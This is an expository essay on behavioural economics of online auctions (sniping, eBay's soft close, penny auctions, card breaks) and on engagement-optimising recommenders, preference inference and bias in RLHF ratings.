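Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu proposed that bidders snipe to hide what they know. If an item has a common value, an expert who bids early shows the others that it is worth having. This could explain some sniping of collectables, but bidders have little to hide about a mobile phone or a concert ticket, and they snipe both more often than crafts. Other researchers see sniping as a defence against shill bidding, in which a seller uses a false account to push up the price. If Ruth enters $100 on the first day, a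 dishonest seller has a week to find her limit by bidding against her.

Someone who bids step by step may also understand the rules. In an earlier model by Hossain, some buyers do not know what an item is worth to them and work it out as they watch the price. They bid many times, but as the end approaches they enter their best estimate even if they are already leading, so a sniper gains little from them. A naive bidder knows her limit but stops raising her bid once she is leading. The two types look alike in a list of bids, although only the naive bidder is making a mistake.

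### How little sniping gains

In August and September 2004, Ely and Hossain bid in 566 auctions of new DVDs. They set a value for each film in advance, averaging $14.05. In 294 auctions they bid that amount on the first day, and in the other 272 they sniped, using a bidding service to enter it in the last five seconds. Sniping raised their average gain by 16 to 18 cents, or just over 1 percent of the value. This result is uncertain because it is statistically significant only under a method that treats the two months as separate batches.

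Sniping had clearer effects on other outcomes. It raised the chance of winning by 9 to 13 percentage points and cut sellers' average revenue by 31 to 40 cents. If every rival had eventually bid their full value, the second-highest value would have set the price no matter when the experimenters bid, and revenue would not have changed. Since revenue fell, some rivals must have bid less than their full value, as Samir did when he thought he was winning.

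The gain from sniping was small because early bidding has an advantage too. An early bid provokes step-by-step bidders, but it also sends other buyers to another copy of the same film. Ely and Hossain faced 2.48 rivals on average when they bid early and 3.90 when they sniped. Part of this gap would appear even if all bidders were fully rational, because an early bid raises the price and deters some buyers who arrive later.

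The auctions in which nobody else bid give better evidence that rivals moved elsewhere. In those auctions, the experimenters gained $3.63 on average after bidding early and $2.71 after sniping, probably because an early bid kept rivals away even from copies with a low opening price. Sniping may gain more for one-off goods, such as a particular painting, because rival bidders have no second copy to turn to.

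In an earlier field experiment, Sean Gray and David Reiley found that sniping lowered final prices by 2.54 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sniping is more common than these gains seem to justify, though a sniper who uses software gives up very little to get them.

### What losers do next

Backus and colleagues studied how sniping affects the bidders who lose. They followed first-time bidders who were leading an eBay auction five minutes before the end and then lost. Some were sniped in the last three seconds, and the rest lost the lead earlier, when they still had time to respond. About 49 percent of the whole sample did not bid in another eBay auction within a year. In the simplest comparisons, this share was 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points higher among sniped bidders than among the rest.

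Snipers prefer some kinds of auction to others, which could bias this comparison, so the researchers also used time zones. When it is midnight in New York, many Californians are still up and bidding, so a first-time bidder is more likely to be outbid with time left to respond. When it is midnight in California, fewer people are awake to bid. In auctions that closed at local midnight, a first-time bidder had almost a 15 percent chance of losing to a snipe on the West Coast and about an 8 percent chance on the East Coast. If sniping is the only way time zones affect whether people return, this difference isolates the effect of a snipe. In the researchers' most restrictive analysis, the estimated effect was about 18 points.

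They write in their summary that sniped bidders are "between 4 and 18 percent less likely to return", but these figures are percentage points. The share who bid again would fall from 51 percent to between about 33 and 47 percent.

The direction of the effect is easier to believe than its size. Adjusting for the type of product reduced the simple estimate to 1.4 points, while other versions of the time-zone analysis gave estimates from 15 to 38 points. Among auctions by eBay's high-volume sellers, the simple comparison showed the opposite effect. The effect also disappeared when the researchers counted every bid in the last six seconds as a snipe. They take this to mean that bidders leave only when they have no time to respond, but few people could respond in five seconds either.

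Leaving the auctions is not always bad for the buyer. The researchers counted buyers who switched to eBay's fixed-price listings as having left, and that switch may be an improvement for someone prone to paying more than the fixed price at auction. Others may have left under a false impression, as Samir would if he thought that a few more seconds would have won him the camera.

Backus, Blake and colleagues (2017) studied another kind of abrupt loss in *Expectation, Disappointment, and Exit*. In the auctions they used, any buyer could end the bidding at once by paying a fixed "Buy It Now" price, leaving the leading bidder no chance to reply. Of 23,439 first-time bidders who lost this way, 28 percent did not bid in another auction within a year. Each extra day in the lead raised that share by 6 to 7 percentage points.

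They explain this by disappointment. The longer a bidder leads, the more reason she has to expect to win, and the more disappointed she is when somebody else takes the item. Annoyance at wasted time fits the evidence less well, because a long lead should then have mattered just as much to bidders who lost it with at least 12 hours to go. Among those bidders, an extra day in the lead changed the share who left by about one percentage point at most, sometimes up and sometimes down.

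Attachment, one of the proposed causes of bidding fever, does not explain the result well either. A bidder who felt the item was already hers should have been more eager to return and bid more for the next one. But bidders who had led for longer returned less often, and those who did return bid no higher.

This estimate is more convincing than the one for sniping because the buyers who ended these auctions did not decide when to end them based on how long the leading bidder had been ahead. Early bidders could still differ from late ones. For example, a bargain hunter who bids low on the first day may lead for a long time. But adjusting for the size and timing of the bid, the item, the seller, and the bidder's age, sex and income barely changed the result.

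### eBay's move to a soft close

eBay began testing Extended Bidding in 2025. cllct's *eBay testing extended bidding for trading cards* reported that the test covered selected trading cards, a category in which eBay had sold $245 million worth that June. A bid in the last two minutes extended the auction by another two. eBay added vehicles early in 2026, and the Australian launch followed in August with the clock cut to 60 seconds. Morton (2026), in *eBay September 2026 Seller News*, reports that the company had by then extended the feature to more categories on all its sites worldwide.

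In the Australian announcement, which Morton quotes, eBay promised a "level playing field" on which buyers could respond to a late bid, and said the winning bid would better reflect "what an item is worth". It also told sellers that the pilot had brought stronger bidding and, in many cases, higher final prices for items in high demand, but gave no figures.

Higher prices would fit older evidence from Yahoo auctions, where Brent Glover and Yaron Raviv found that items sold for substantially more with a soft close than with a hard close. They suspected that less sniping was the reason. But sellers could choose between the two rules, so those who chose a soft close may have differed in other ways.

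Many buyers objected to the change. One of Steiner's readers, a professional buyer of collectables, had bought almost 500 items in July and kept between 125 and 225 snipe bids waiting at any time. This reader expected the change to make that way of working impossible. Another wrote that many people snipe mainly for convenience, and a third wrote that bidding at the last second was the fun of it. One reader predicted more "buyer regret".

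In a British forum thread, *After BPF and SD what next is eBay planning to hack off*, a user expected more winners to refuse to pay once prices rose above what they had planned to pay. But a seller who also buys on eBay welcomed the change, having lost several auctions to bids made with one or two seconds left. These commenters are not a random sample of eBay's users, so their remarks show why people snipe but not how many would lose from a soft close.

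Poshmark, a resale site that also hosts live video auctions, moved in the opposite direction in 2025 by introducing an option called Sudden Death, which lets a seller run the clock down with no extension. Until then, its live auctions had always extended after late bids. According to Morton, the purpose is to create urgency.

A soft close can serve the same purpose if the extension is short. Sellers on eBay's live video channel can choose an extension that adds five seconds when somebody bids in the last five (Value Added Resource, *eBay Tests Extended Bidding For Trading Card Auctions*). That is only enough time to press the button again, whereas Amazon's ten-minute extension gave a bidder time to look up the price elsewhere. When eBay (2025) announced the channel's Australian launch, it said that these extended auctions would give every enthusiast "a fair chance", while its country manager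 spoke of Australians' love of "the thrill of the chase".

### Whom each rule serves

Suppose again that Samir leads with a $40 bid when Ruth enters $100 in the last three seconds. The effect of a soft close depends on what Samir would do with the extra time.

| What the camera is worth to Samir, and where he stops | Hard close | Soft close |
|---|---|---|
| Worth $80; he stops at $80 | Ruth pays $41 | Ruth pays $81 |
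| Worth $80; in the excitement he goes on to $95 | Ruth pays $41 | Ruth pays $96 |
| Worth $80; in the excitement he goes on to $110 | Ruth pays $41 | Samir pays about $100 |
| Worth $120; he stops at $120 | Ruth pays $41 | Samir pays about $100 |

The seller earns more under the soft close in every row. If the camera is worth $120 to Samir, the soft close also does better at getting it to the person who values it most, and eBay's case for fairness holds. If it is worth $80 to him but he bids up to $110, he pays about $20 too much for a camera that Ruth would have valued more. The price and the winner are the same in both cases, so eBay cannot tell from sales data which is more common. The higher prices in its pilot could have arisen because the extra minute let people bid what an item was worth to them, or because it gave bidding fever time to develop.

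The evidence suggests that auction fever is a real risk, but its size is hard to estimate. Quick replies from a human rival raise what people are willing to pay, and a 60-second clock that restarts with every bid encourages such replies. But a long history of earlier bids did not make people pay more for the DVDs in Podwol and Schneider's study. A soft close could also calm some bidders, since nobody has to decide within three seconds.

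A long exchange of bids can also be unpleasant in ways that the price does not capture. Rosato (2026), in *Dropout Disclosure in English Auctions with Loss-Averse Bidders*, models bidders who are hurt more by bad news about their chance of winning than they are pleased by good news. Their hopes sink as the price climbs and jump whenever a rival drops out. Announcing each exit can raise or lower the seller's revenue in this model. But if bidders care about news that reaches them while they wait, it leaves them worse off overall than the best outcome they could have had with exits kept secret. Rosato does not compare closing rules, but each extension on eBay would add another round of such news.

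A hard close has one advantage for buyers who worry about their self-control. A buyer can schedule a single bid with a sniping service, so she sets her maximum while she is calm and need not watch the last minutes. The service therefore works as a mild commitment device. Under a soft close she can still enter her maximum and walk away, but rivals who raise their bids step by step then have time to push the price up towards it. She would pay more because other buyers gave in to bidding fever, even though she had protected herself from it.

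## Checking what the platform earns from overbidding

eBay told sellers that its soft close had brought higher prices, but higher prices are worth much more to sellers than to eBay. When Einav, Kuchler and colleagues (2011), in *Learning from Seller Experiments in Online Markets*, described the site, its commission on auction sales was 9 percent. If a buyer paid $10 more than she would have wanted to on reflection, the seller kept $9.10 of it and eBay kept 90 cents.

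Suppose this buyer normally spends $200 a year on the site, which brings eBay $18. If the bad purchase makes her 5 percentage points more likely to stay away for the next year, eBay loses 90 cents on average, which wipes out its gain. A seller who will probably never deal with her again has no such reason for restraint. To find out whether a company profits from overbidding, an analyst therefore needs to know how much the format adds to its revenue, how much buyers lose, and how many of them come back.

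Return visits are easy to misread. A buyer may come back because she was pleased or because she never noticed that she had overpaid. She may also leave after a fair auction, as some people seem to have done after losing to a last-minute bid.

### How a penny auction makes money

A company that sells its own goods keeps the whole overpayment, so it has more to gain from overbidding. Penny auction websites work this way. The first, Swoopo, opened in Germany in 2005, and by November 2010 at least 125 such sites were competing for American customers (Wang and Xu, 2013, *Selling a Dollar for More Than a Dollar?*).

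1. Customers buy bids in advance, often at 75 cents each.
2. Each bid raises the item's price by a small step, typically one cent. It also puts the bidder in the lead and adds time to the clock.
3. If the clock runs out before anyone else bids, the leader buys the item at the current price.
4. Nobody gets back the money they spent on bids.

Suppose a laptop worth $500 sells for $10 in an auction where each bid costs 75 cents and raises the price by one cent. Customers must have placed 1,000 bids, which bring in $750. With the winner's $10, the company receives $760, or $260 more than the laptop is worth. A winner who placed 80 of the bids pays $70 in all and saves $430. The other bidders lose $690 between them. Wang and Xu describe a real auction in which an iPad sold for $64.97. The winner had placed 70 bids and paid $117.47 in total, while the website took in $4,937.72.

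In an ordinary auction only the winner pays, so a researcher can look for overpayment by comparing the final price with a shop's price. In a penny auction that comparison would show a large discount and miss the losses, because the final price leaves out the fees that losing bidders paid to bid.

Even so, one profitable auction does not show that any bidder made a mistake. A bid wins only if nobody bids after it. If the item is worth v, the price is p and the chance that nobody bids again is h, then a bid is worth h(v − p) on average. In theory, when rational bidders keep an auction going, this equals the cost of a bid, c, so h = c/(v − p). For the laptop at $10, h is 0.75/490, or about 1 in 650. If bidders behaved this way, the company would take in $500 per laptop on average, and about 22 percent of its laptop auctions would reach 1,000 bids by chance alone.

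*The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions* (Augenblick, 2016) compared this prediction with about 166,000 Swoopo auctions from 2005 to 2009, valuing the goods at Amazon's prices where possible. Swoopo lost money on slightly more than half of the auctions, but on average it took in 51 percent more than the item was worth, for a total profit of $26 million by this measure. The 2,187 auctions for cash are especially strong evidence, because bidders could hardly be mistaken about what cash is worth. On average they paid about twice its face value.

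### Why bidders kept going

The sunk-cost fallacy is the mistake of continuing because of money already spent. A penny bidder who has spent $60 has lost it whether she wins or not, so she should bid again only if the next bid is worth 75 cents.

Augenblick found that bidders became more willing to continue as they spent more. Bids were worth roughly what they cost early in an auction, but late in a long one, a 75-cent bid was worth only 18 to 24 cents on average. Bidders who had placed only a few bids had more than a 10 percent chance of quitting after their next one, compared with less than 1 percent for those who had placed hundreds.

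Keen bidders would produce some of this pattern, because they spend more and stay longer. Augenblick therefore compared each person's behaviour across auctions. When their spending in an auction doubled, their chance of leaving after a bid fell by about 1.9 percentage points, almost the same effect as doubling the item's value. In auctions that did not allow automatic bidding, the effect of spending was about half that of value. Money spent in other recent auctions had hardly any influence, so people seem to have treated their spending on each item separately.

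This comparison cannot rule out that the same person wanted an item more on some days than on others, as Augenblick acknowledges. A taste for risk and the pleasure of winning also seem to have contributed. But Gonçalves and Fonseca (2016) also found in *Learning through simultaneous play* that people became less likely to drop out as they placed more bids.

### Whether losing bidders learn or leave

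Wang and Xu had nearly complete records from BigDeal, another large penny auction site. Between November 2009 and April 2011, 207,069 people placed 22.6 million bids there. Half of these bidders were active for only one day and placed no more than 22 bids.

| Auctions entered | Share of bidders | Share of regular auctions won | Combined gain or loss | Share who lost money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 or fewer | 89.2% | 11.7% | −$3.56 million | 94% |
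| 16 to 49 | 9.0% | 23.9% | −$1.24 million | 87% |
| 50 or more | 1.8% | 64.4% | +$0.81 million | 68% |

Most people who lost money learned to stop bidding rather than to bid better. The median loss was about $9, and one person in a hundred lost more than about $350. Even among the most persistent bidders, about two-thirds lost money, while a few made large profits. Those few usually bid either at the start of the 30-second countdown, to discourage rivals, or at the last moment, after seeing whether anyone else would bid.

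Unlike a normal shop, BigDeal therefore stood to lose from a high return rate, and most of the people returning would probably have lost too. Most of its profit in a typical week came from people who had joined within the past seven days, and in most weeks it lost money on those who had joined more than four weeks earlier. The site allowed each person only ten wins in 30 days, which limited what experts could take from it.

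Wang and Xu conclude that the business needs a "revolving door" of new customers who lose money. BigDeal gained $3.99 million in total, or about $19 per bidder, before any savings from buying goods wholesale. That money had to cover advertising, staff and all other expenses. BigDeal closed in August 2011, a few months after Swoopo's parent company filed for bankruptcy. Penny auction sites had 25 percent as many visitors as eBay in November 2010, but only 12 percent as many in October 2011.

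Augenblick is less confident that bidders' learning puts penny auction sites out of business. Inexperienced Swoopo bidders lost, on average, about 60 cents of every 75-cent bid, and only people who had placed tens of thousands of bids came out slightly ahead. Wang and Xu object that this average mixes skilled bidders, who profited from their first few auctions, with unskilled ones who never improved. But Augenblick also found that traffic to 115 penny auction sites generally grew between 2008 and 2012. In 2012 the market leader, QuiBids, was making an estimated $550,000 a week on goods worth about $1.25 million. Both accounts agree that individual customers can learn quickly while the company goes on profiting from newcomers, but they disagree about how long the supply of newcomers lasts.

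BigDeal also reduced its customers' losses by letting losers in most auctions put the money they had spent on bids towards buying the same item at the site's list price. One person who had spent $800.25 on bids in an iPad auction could get an iPad for another $99.74. Amazon's prices averaged 78 percent of BigDeal's, so people who used the option typically lost only the markup over Amazon's price instead of everything they had spent on bids. The option may help explain why BigDeal's margin over the value of its goods was only 15 percent. It also made the site safer to try and could have attracted people who would otherwise have stayed away.

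### Shipping fees and low starting prices

Sellers can also profit from smaller details that buyers overlook. A careful bidder who values a CD at $12 should bid $12 if shipping is free and $8 if shipping costs $4. *Plus Shipping and Handling* (Hossain and Morgan, 2006) tested whether people do this, using matched pairs of eBay auctions for CDs and Xbox games. Both listings in a pair had the same minimum total price, but one charged more of it as shipping. An earlier version of the study, *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, describes the design and results of the 80 auctions.

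| Goods and lowest total price | Lower shipping fee | Higher shipping fee | Pairs in which the higher fee earned more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDs, $4 | Opens at $4, free shipping | Opens at $0.01, shipping $3.99 | 9 of 10 |
| Xbox games, $4 | Opens at $4, free shipping | Opens at $0.01, shipping $3.99 | 7 of 10 |
| CDs, $8 | Opens at $6, shipping $2 | Opens at $2, shipping $6 | 4 of 8 (two CDs never sold) |
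| Xbox games, $8 | Opens at $6, shipping $2 | Opens at $2, shipping $6 | 10 of 10 |

For Xbox games with an $8 minimum, the higher fee raised total revenue by $4.11, or 11 percent. It made no clear difference for CDs with the same minimum, possibly because the $6 fee was more than buyers expected to pay for posting a CD, so they noticed it.

Inattention to shipping is a plausible explanation for the other results, but every listing with a higher shipping fee also had a lower opening price, which could have attracted bidders by itself. In 29 of the 38 pairs that the researchers compared, the listing that received its first bid earlier also earned more. On average, buyers still paid well below Amazon's prices, so the fee reduced their savings. Einav and colleagues studied thousands of cases in which eBay sellers had changed the fee on an otherwise identical listing, and also concluded that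 buyers do not take shipping fully into account.

On shipping fees, eBay's interests were closer to the buyers' than to the sellers'. For years it charged no commission on these fees. At a 9 percent commission, a seller who charged $14 plus $6 for shipping paid eBay $1.26, while one who charged $20 with free shipping paid $1.80. eBay encouraged free shipping, which made prices easier to compare and brought in more commission.

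Low starting prices could exploit a different mistake. In 2008, Uri Simonsohn and Dan Ariely argued that buyers herd into auctions that already have many bids, even when a low starting price is the only reason for those bids. They found that auctions with low starting prices did not always sell for more on average. But once bidding in a low-start auction had passed a similar auction's opening price, the low-start auction tended to sell for more.

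Podwol and Schneider's matched DVD sales, described in the section on excitement and rivalry, did not show this effect. Einav and colleagues offer some evidence for it. They compared 494,170 auctions in which eBay sellers varied the starting price of the same item. When the starting price was below about 60 percent of the item's usual fixed price, items that sold fetched around 80 percent of the fixed price on average, however low the start. But very high final prices were more common after a very low start than after a moderate one.

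That last result fits herding, but it also fits sensible bidders who look for auctions with low prices and then compete with each other. A seller who relies on this result also takes a risk, because a low starting price almost guarantees a sale, even at a poor price. Podwol and Schneider's experiment is better controlled, while Einav and colleagues cover a far wider range of goods. Neither study shows that a low starting price reliably makes buyers overpay.

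Einav and colleagues also checked how often eBay buyers paid more than the same seller's fixed price. Of 1.18 million successful auctions, fewer than 20 percent ended above that price, and only about 5 percent ended more than $10 above it. The average auction was 16 percent cheaper. Overpayment was much rarer than in Lee and Malmendier's board-game auctions, where prices were compared with those of other sellers.

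### Why sellers moved to fixed prices

Most sellers gave up auctions, though they should have wanted to keep them if auctions routinely made people overpay. *Auctions versus Posted Prices in Online Markets* (Einav, Farronato and colleagues, 2018) traces this change on eBay. According to a 2016 version of the article, the fixed-price share of sales by value rose from 21 percent in 2005 to 52 percent in 2009, excluding less common formats such as auctions with a "Buy It Now" price.

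The arrival of professional sellers explains little of the shift. Of the 30.5-point rise, 25.7 points occurred within the same categories of goods and types of seller. Instead, sellers came to get less from auctions. In 2003, an item sold by auction fetched 4.7 percent less than the same seller got for it at a fixed price. By 2009 the discount was 16.5 percent. Auctions were still more likely to end in a sale, but sale rates had fallen for both formats.

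Einav and colleagues consider two causes. Buyers had better alternatives, as rival shops and search tools improved, and they had become less willing to put up with the waiting and uncertainty of an auction. To measure this reluctance, the researchers compared the auction starting price and the fixed price at which an item was equally likely to sell. The starting price had to be lower by about 8 percent of the item's usual price in 2003, and by 16 percent in 2009. Over the same years, better alternatives reduced what buyers would pay under either format by about 14 percent.

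The reluctance mattered more, even though it grew by less, because it affected only auctions. In 2003, 48 percent of auctions ended in a sale, so an extra reluctance of 8.7 percent of the item's usual price cost auction sellers 0.48 × 8.7, or about 4.2 percent of that price per listing. Better alternatives also hurt fixed-price sellers, who sold 40 percent of their listings, so these alternatives added only (0.48 − 0.40) × 14.4, or about 1.2 percent, to the disadvantage of auctions. With 2009 sale rates, reluctance still matters about twice as much overall, although the two causes are roughly equal for standard goods such as electronics.

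Sellers gave a similar account. One of the fifteen who answered the researchers' survey wrote that buyers "just want to buy at a good price and be done". Auctions remained common for unusual goods whose value is hard to guess. In 2009, sellers auctioned 79 percent of listings labelled "used" and 44 percent of those labelled "new".

The market moved away from a format that can lead people to overpay, but this is weak evidence that markets correct overpayment, because the buyers who switched gave up a discount on average. Some may have switched because they had overpaid before and no longer trusted themselves, but the estimate of reluctance doesn't distinguish that reason from impatience or boredom. Buyers of more than 100 items a year also got an average discount of 20 percent at auction, compared with 12 percent for buyers of fewer than five.

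Penny auctions suggest that bidders are likely to correct their mistakes quickly when the loss is obvious. A bidder who has spent $40 and received nothing can see her loss at once, and most such bidders left within days. Someone who pays too much for a board game still gets the game and may never learn about the cheaper offer, which may be why experience did not help the bidders Lee and Malmendier studied. Competition helps buyers who know they have lost money but gives little protection to those who don't.

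### Live auctions and card breaks

Auctions have since grown again in a faster form. On the shopping app Whatnot, sellers show goods on live video and auction them one after another against a short countdown. Globes' *אפליקציית הקניות בלייב שאנשים מתרוששים בה* (2026), a Hebrew version of a Wall Street Journal feature, reports that Whatnot began in 2019 and by August 2026 held about 60 percent of the live-shopping market in North America and Europe. Its headline describes Whatnot as an app on which people are going broke. Trading cards are a big attraction, but sellers also auction clothes, tools and food.

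These auctions combine time pressure, human rivals and an audience, all conditions linked to arousal in Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan's model. Because the auctions are fast, small losses can also add up quickly. Someone who overpays by $4 on each of 15 items in an evening loses $60, though no single purchase seems worth worrying about. These features make a high rate of overpayment plausible but don't establish one.

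The most serious complaints against Whatnot are about card breaks, which raise a separate problem. In a break, a seller sells shares, called slots, in a sealed box of sports cards, then opens the box on video. A slot may entitle the buyer to every card from one team, with popular teams costing more. In a randomised break, everyone pays the same and a wheel, dice or a draw decides who gets which team. ESPN's *Could box breaking be considered gambling or a lottery?* reports that one $50 random slot in 2019 yielded a unique Luka Dončić card, but that buyers more often receive cards worth a fraction of what they paid.

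Rob Veres, a card-shop owner who does not run breaks, gave ESPN an example in which thirty slots at $50 each bring in $1,500 for a box that he sells for $1,100. The group pays about 36 percent more than it would in his shop. He also said that 85 percent of participants lose money. That figure comes from a competitor and needs better evidence, but a group that pays $1,500 for a $1,100 box should expect to lose on average unless such boxes usually contain cards worth more than their price.

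In spring 2026 the attorney Paul Lesko filed an arbitration demand against Whatnot for nearly 70 customers. They allege that randomised breaks are illegal lotteries under California law, and that the company runs an unregulated online casino that encourages compulsive spending. Lesko said his clients had spent more than $252 million on the platform. If he meant only those in the filing, that is about $3.6 million each. This spending total doesn't subtract the value of the cards they received, so it doesn't measure their losses. A separate lawsuit from July 2025 accuses Whatnot and a competitor, Fanatics Live, of running unlicensed lotteries and failing to pay the required taxes. California's justice department declined to join it.

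Whatnot "absolutely" rejected the arbitration demand's description of its business. It said that it strictly enforces a ban on gambling, that collectors have held breaks in shops and at conventions for generations, and that only 4 percent of its sellers run them. The 4 percent figure does not measure how much of the company's revenue comes from breaks, since a few sellers could account for a large share of spending.

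The company also requires account holders to be at least 18, though younger teenagers may use a parent's account with permission. It requires breakers to give every customer at least one card, but neither rule limits how much an adult can spend.

The auction and the lottery can each cause harm without the other. In a live auction for a particular card, the buyer is uncertain only about the price, while in a random break at a flat price, she is uncertain only about what she will get. If a seller auctions random slots, the buyer faces both kinds of uncertainty.

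Suppose a slot has a 1 percent chance of containing a $1,000 card and otherwise yields cards worth $2, so its contents are worth $11.98 on average. A buyer who enjoys the gamble would pay $15 for it when calm, but in the countdown she bids $30 and wins at that price. She has paid $3.02 for the pleasure of gambling and another $15 because of the auction. A longer countdown might save her the $15, but it wouldn't help a compulsive gambler who buys slots at a flat price all night. If random slots were banned, someone who overbids on cards she can see would still do so.

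The two elements also differ in law. Rick Trachok, a law lecturer, told ESPN that gambling requires a wager, chance and a prize. Bidding too much for a known card involves no chance, so it does not meet that definition, whether or not the buyer regrets it. Even if the customers win, an arbitrator's decision about random breaks would not change the countdowns.

### eBay's end to cancellations

eBay made it harder to back out of a winning bid at the same time as live auctions were speeding up bidding. From 13 May 2026, buyers in the United States no longer have a button to cancel an order after winning an auction. Morton quotes the company's notice to sellers in *eBay Makes Auctions Final, Removing Option For Buyers To Cancel Winning Bids*. A buyer can still ask the seller to cancel, but the seller may refuse and can then have any resulting negative feedback removed. The rule does not cover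 fixed-price listings or eBay's live video channel.

eBay's reasons were that cancellations disrupt sales, reduce an item's value and create extra work. The sellers whom Morton quotes mostly agreed, and some said that eBay should have acted years earlier. Other bidders have a stake in the rule too, because a person who bids carelessly and then cancels may have driven away somebody who meant to pay. If cancelling is free, a bid is also weaker evidence of what the bidder wants. People who know that they will have to pay have more reason to decide on a limit first.

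Removing the cancellation button hurts buyers who made a mistake or got carried away. Some sellers expect these buyers to claim falsely that an item was not as described so that they can return it. One predicted that sellers would cancel for unhappy buyers to avoid trouble, and that eBay would then congratulate itself on the fall in buyer cancellations. The number of cancellations was already an imperfect measure of regret, because people also cancel when they find a better price or run short of money. Without the button, it will fall even if buyers regret their purchases as often as before.

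A better check would compare returns, unpaid orders and repeat purchases before and after May 2026, with fixed-price buyers on the same site as a comparison group. If auction buyers returned more goods or bought less often after the change, but fixed-price buyers did not, the rule would probably have shifted the effects of regret to returns or later purchases. eBay extended its soft close to more categories during the same year, so the analyst would have to separate auctions that gained both rules from those that gained only one.

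## How a system trained on behaviour learns to serve impulse

A company can serve its users badly without wanting to profit from their mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues show this by extending the model from the opening section, in which a user decides deliberately after every item whether to continue. The extended model divides the user into system 1, which acts on impulse, and system 2, which weighs long-run value.

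### A user with two minds

Items are worth v̄ to system 2 on average. With probability p, an item also appeals to system 1, and the user then moves on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. As before, W is what the same time would be worth elsewhere, and q is the chance after each item that the user still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness" and q its span.

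A session has two phases. While system 2 still wants more, the user consumes 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. After that the items are worth nothing to her, but she stays for another p/(1 − p) items on average because system 1 keeps responding, and each one costs her W. Session length T and net benefit S therefore average:

- E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- E[S] = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

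If the net benefit would be negative, system 2 keeps her off the platform. The table sets W at 1 and compares three changes that each double the average session length.

| Content | p | q | v̄ | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1/2 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds her interest for longer | 0 | 3/4 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
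| Padded out | 0 | 3/4 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |

A company that measures only session length cannot tell these changes apart, although one doubles the user's benefit and the others halve it. Padding can harm users even when impulse plays no part, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces a short one that would have been enough. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content serves users worse than the best content available, the most engaging content is either more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value.

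If the company keeps raising p, sessions reach six items at p = 0.8, where the user's net benefit is zero. Beyond that, she quits "cold turkey". Moreishness isn't always bad, though, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more enjoyable. If v̄ = 3 + p, for example, the user's benefit peaks at about 4.2 when p is 0.29, but sessions keep getting longer until p is 0.85, where her benefit is again zero. A company that raised p to increase engagement would therefore help her at first, then reduce her benefit once p passed 0.29.

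The model assumes that the company wants its users to be happy. The company still goes wrong because it observes T but not S, like a host who sees that a guest has finished the crisps and refills the bowl. A browser plug-in that reordered the feed on the user's behalf would make the same mistake if it relied on the same data. Advertising income may give a company another reason to lengthen sessions, but removing the adverts would not solve this problem.

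### Why more behaviour does not reveal the goal

A company cannot solve the problem by recording behaviour in more detail without making further assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents her goals, and a "planner", which turns those goals into actions and includes all her biases. Even an observer who knew exactly what she would do in every situation could not tell from that alone which actions served her goals and which were errors, because any set of goals can be paired with a planner that produces the same behaviour.

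Take a user who watches videos until two in the morning. All of these accounts fit her behaviour perfectly:

- She wants to do exactly what she does, and makes no mistakes.
- She wants the opposite, and always chooses the worst action for her goals.
- She has no goals, and would behave this way whatever she wanted.

Most people would say instead that she enjoyed the first hour and then found it hard to stop, but that account fits her behaviour no better than the others. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that the three odd accounts are among the simplest available in any reasonable programming language. They also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible account is more complex because it must specify how strong each bias is and when it operates.

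A perfect statistical fit is little reassurance. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a trivial way to achieve one by setting the reward for each action equal to the logarithm of how often people take it. If users continue to the next video 90 percent of the time, continuing gets a higher reward than leaving, and the model reproduces their behaviour exactly. It may still predict badly when the interface changes, because the reward doesn't separate what people value now from what they expect to follow.

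*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a user who learns by trial and error but misjudges some of her experiences. If half of her bad experiences feel good to her, options that are really good 40 and 20 percent of the time will seem good 70 and 60 percent of the time. She will then act exactly like a user who judges every experience correctly and whose options really are good 70 and 60 percent of the time, so no amount of observation can distinguish the two users.

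An experiment can reveal some biases. A user with confirmation bias discounts bad results more heavily the more she already trusts an option. If the system makes a trusted option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user will abandon it, while a biased one will probably stay. Biechy and colleagues show that a long enough run of failures can separate the two with any desired reliability, if the user was confident enough at the start. But the test fails for some fixed biases, deliberately gives people worse results, and depends on knowing what form the bias takes. An experiment only adds behaviour in a new situation, and Armstrong and Mindermann's proof holds even when behaviour in every situation is known.

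### Assumptions and data that help

People constantly judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they did not learn from observation alone. Kleinberg and colleagues make an assumption of this kind when they treat system 2's preferences as the user's. In Bernheim and Rangel's terms, they prune the impulsive choices. *Recommended Selves* (2026) takes a similar position, arguing that clicks and viewing time correlate poorly with people's second-order desires (their desires about which desires to have).

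Under that assumption, a modest amount of other data becomes useful. For example, a company could ask users how satisfied they were after each session and compare the answers with session length. In the table's example of content that holds interest for longer, the benefit rises by 2 with every item. With content that is harder to stop watching, the benefit peaks at about 2.4 in sessions of four items and is negative from eleven items on. This comparison would not detect padded content, because its benefit also rises with session length, by 0.5 per item. The company would have to compare average satisfaction before and after the change to detect it.

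If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, users have probably noticed that it serves them badly. Suggested breaks can also help, since they give users a chance to decide with system 2 whether to stay. If many users leave at the first break, that suggests impulse had been keeping them there.

Interpreting ratings of chatbot replies also requires assumptions. The formula in the opening section assumes that raters' errors are random. Random errors tend to cancel out over many ratings, but if most raters are impressed by a confident tone, the reward model will learn that bias as a preference. The general form of the formula multiplies the gap between two scores by a number β, which represents how reliably people choose the better option. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a lower β wherever bias is likely, so that training relies less on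 those ratings. Somebody must still decide where bias is likely, and a lower β reduces the influence of a biased rating but doesn't reverse it.

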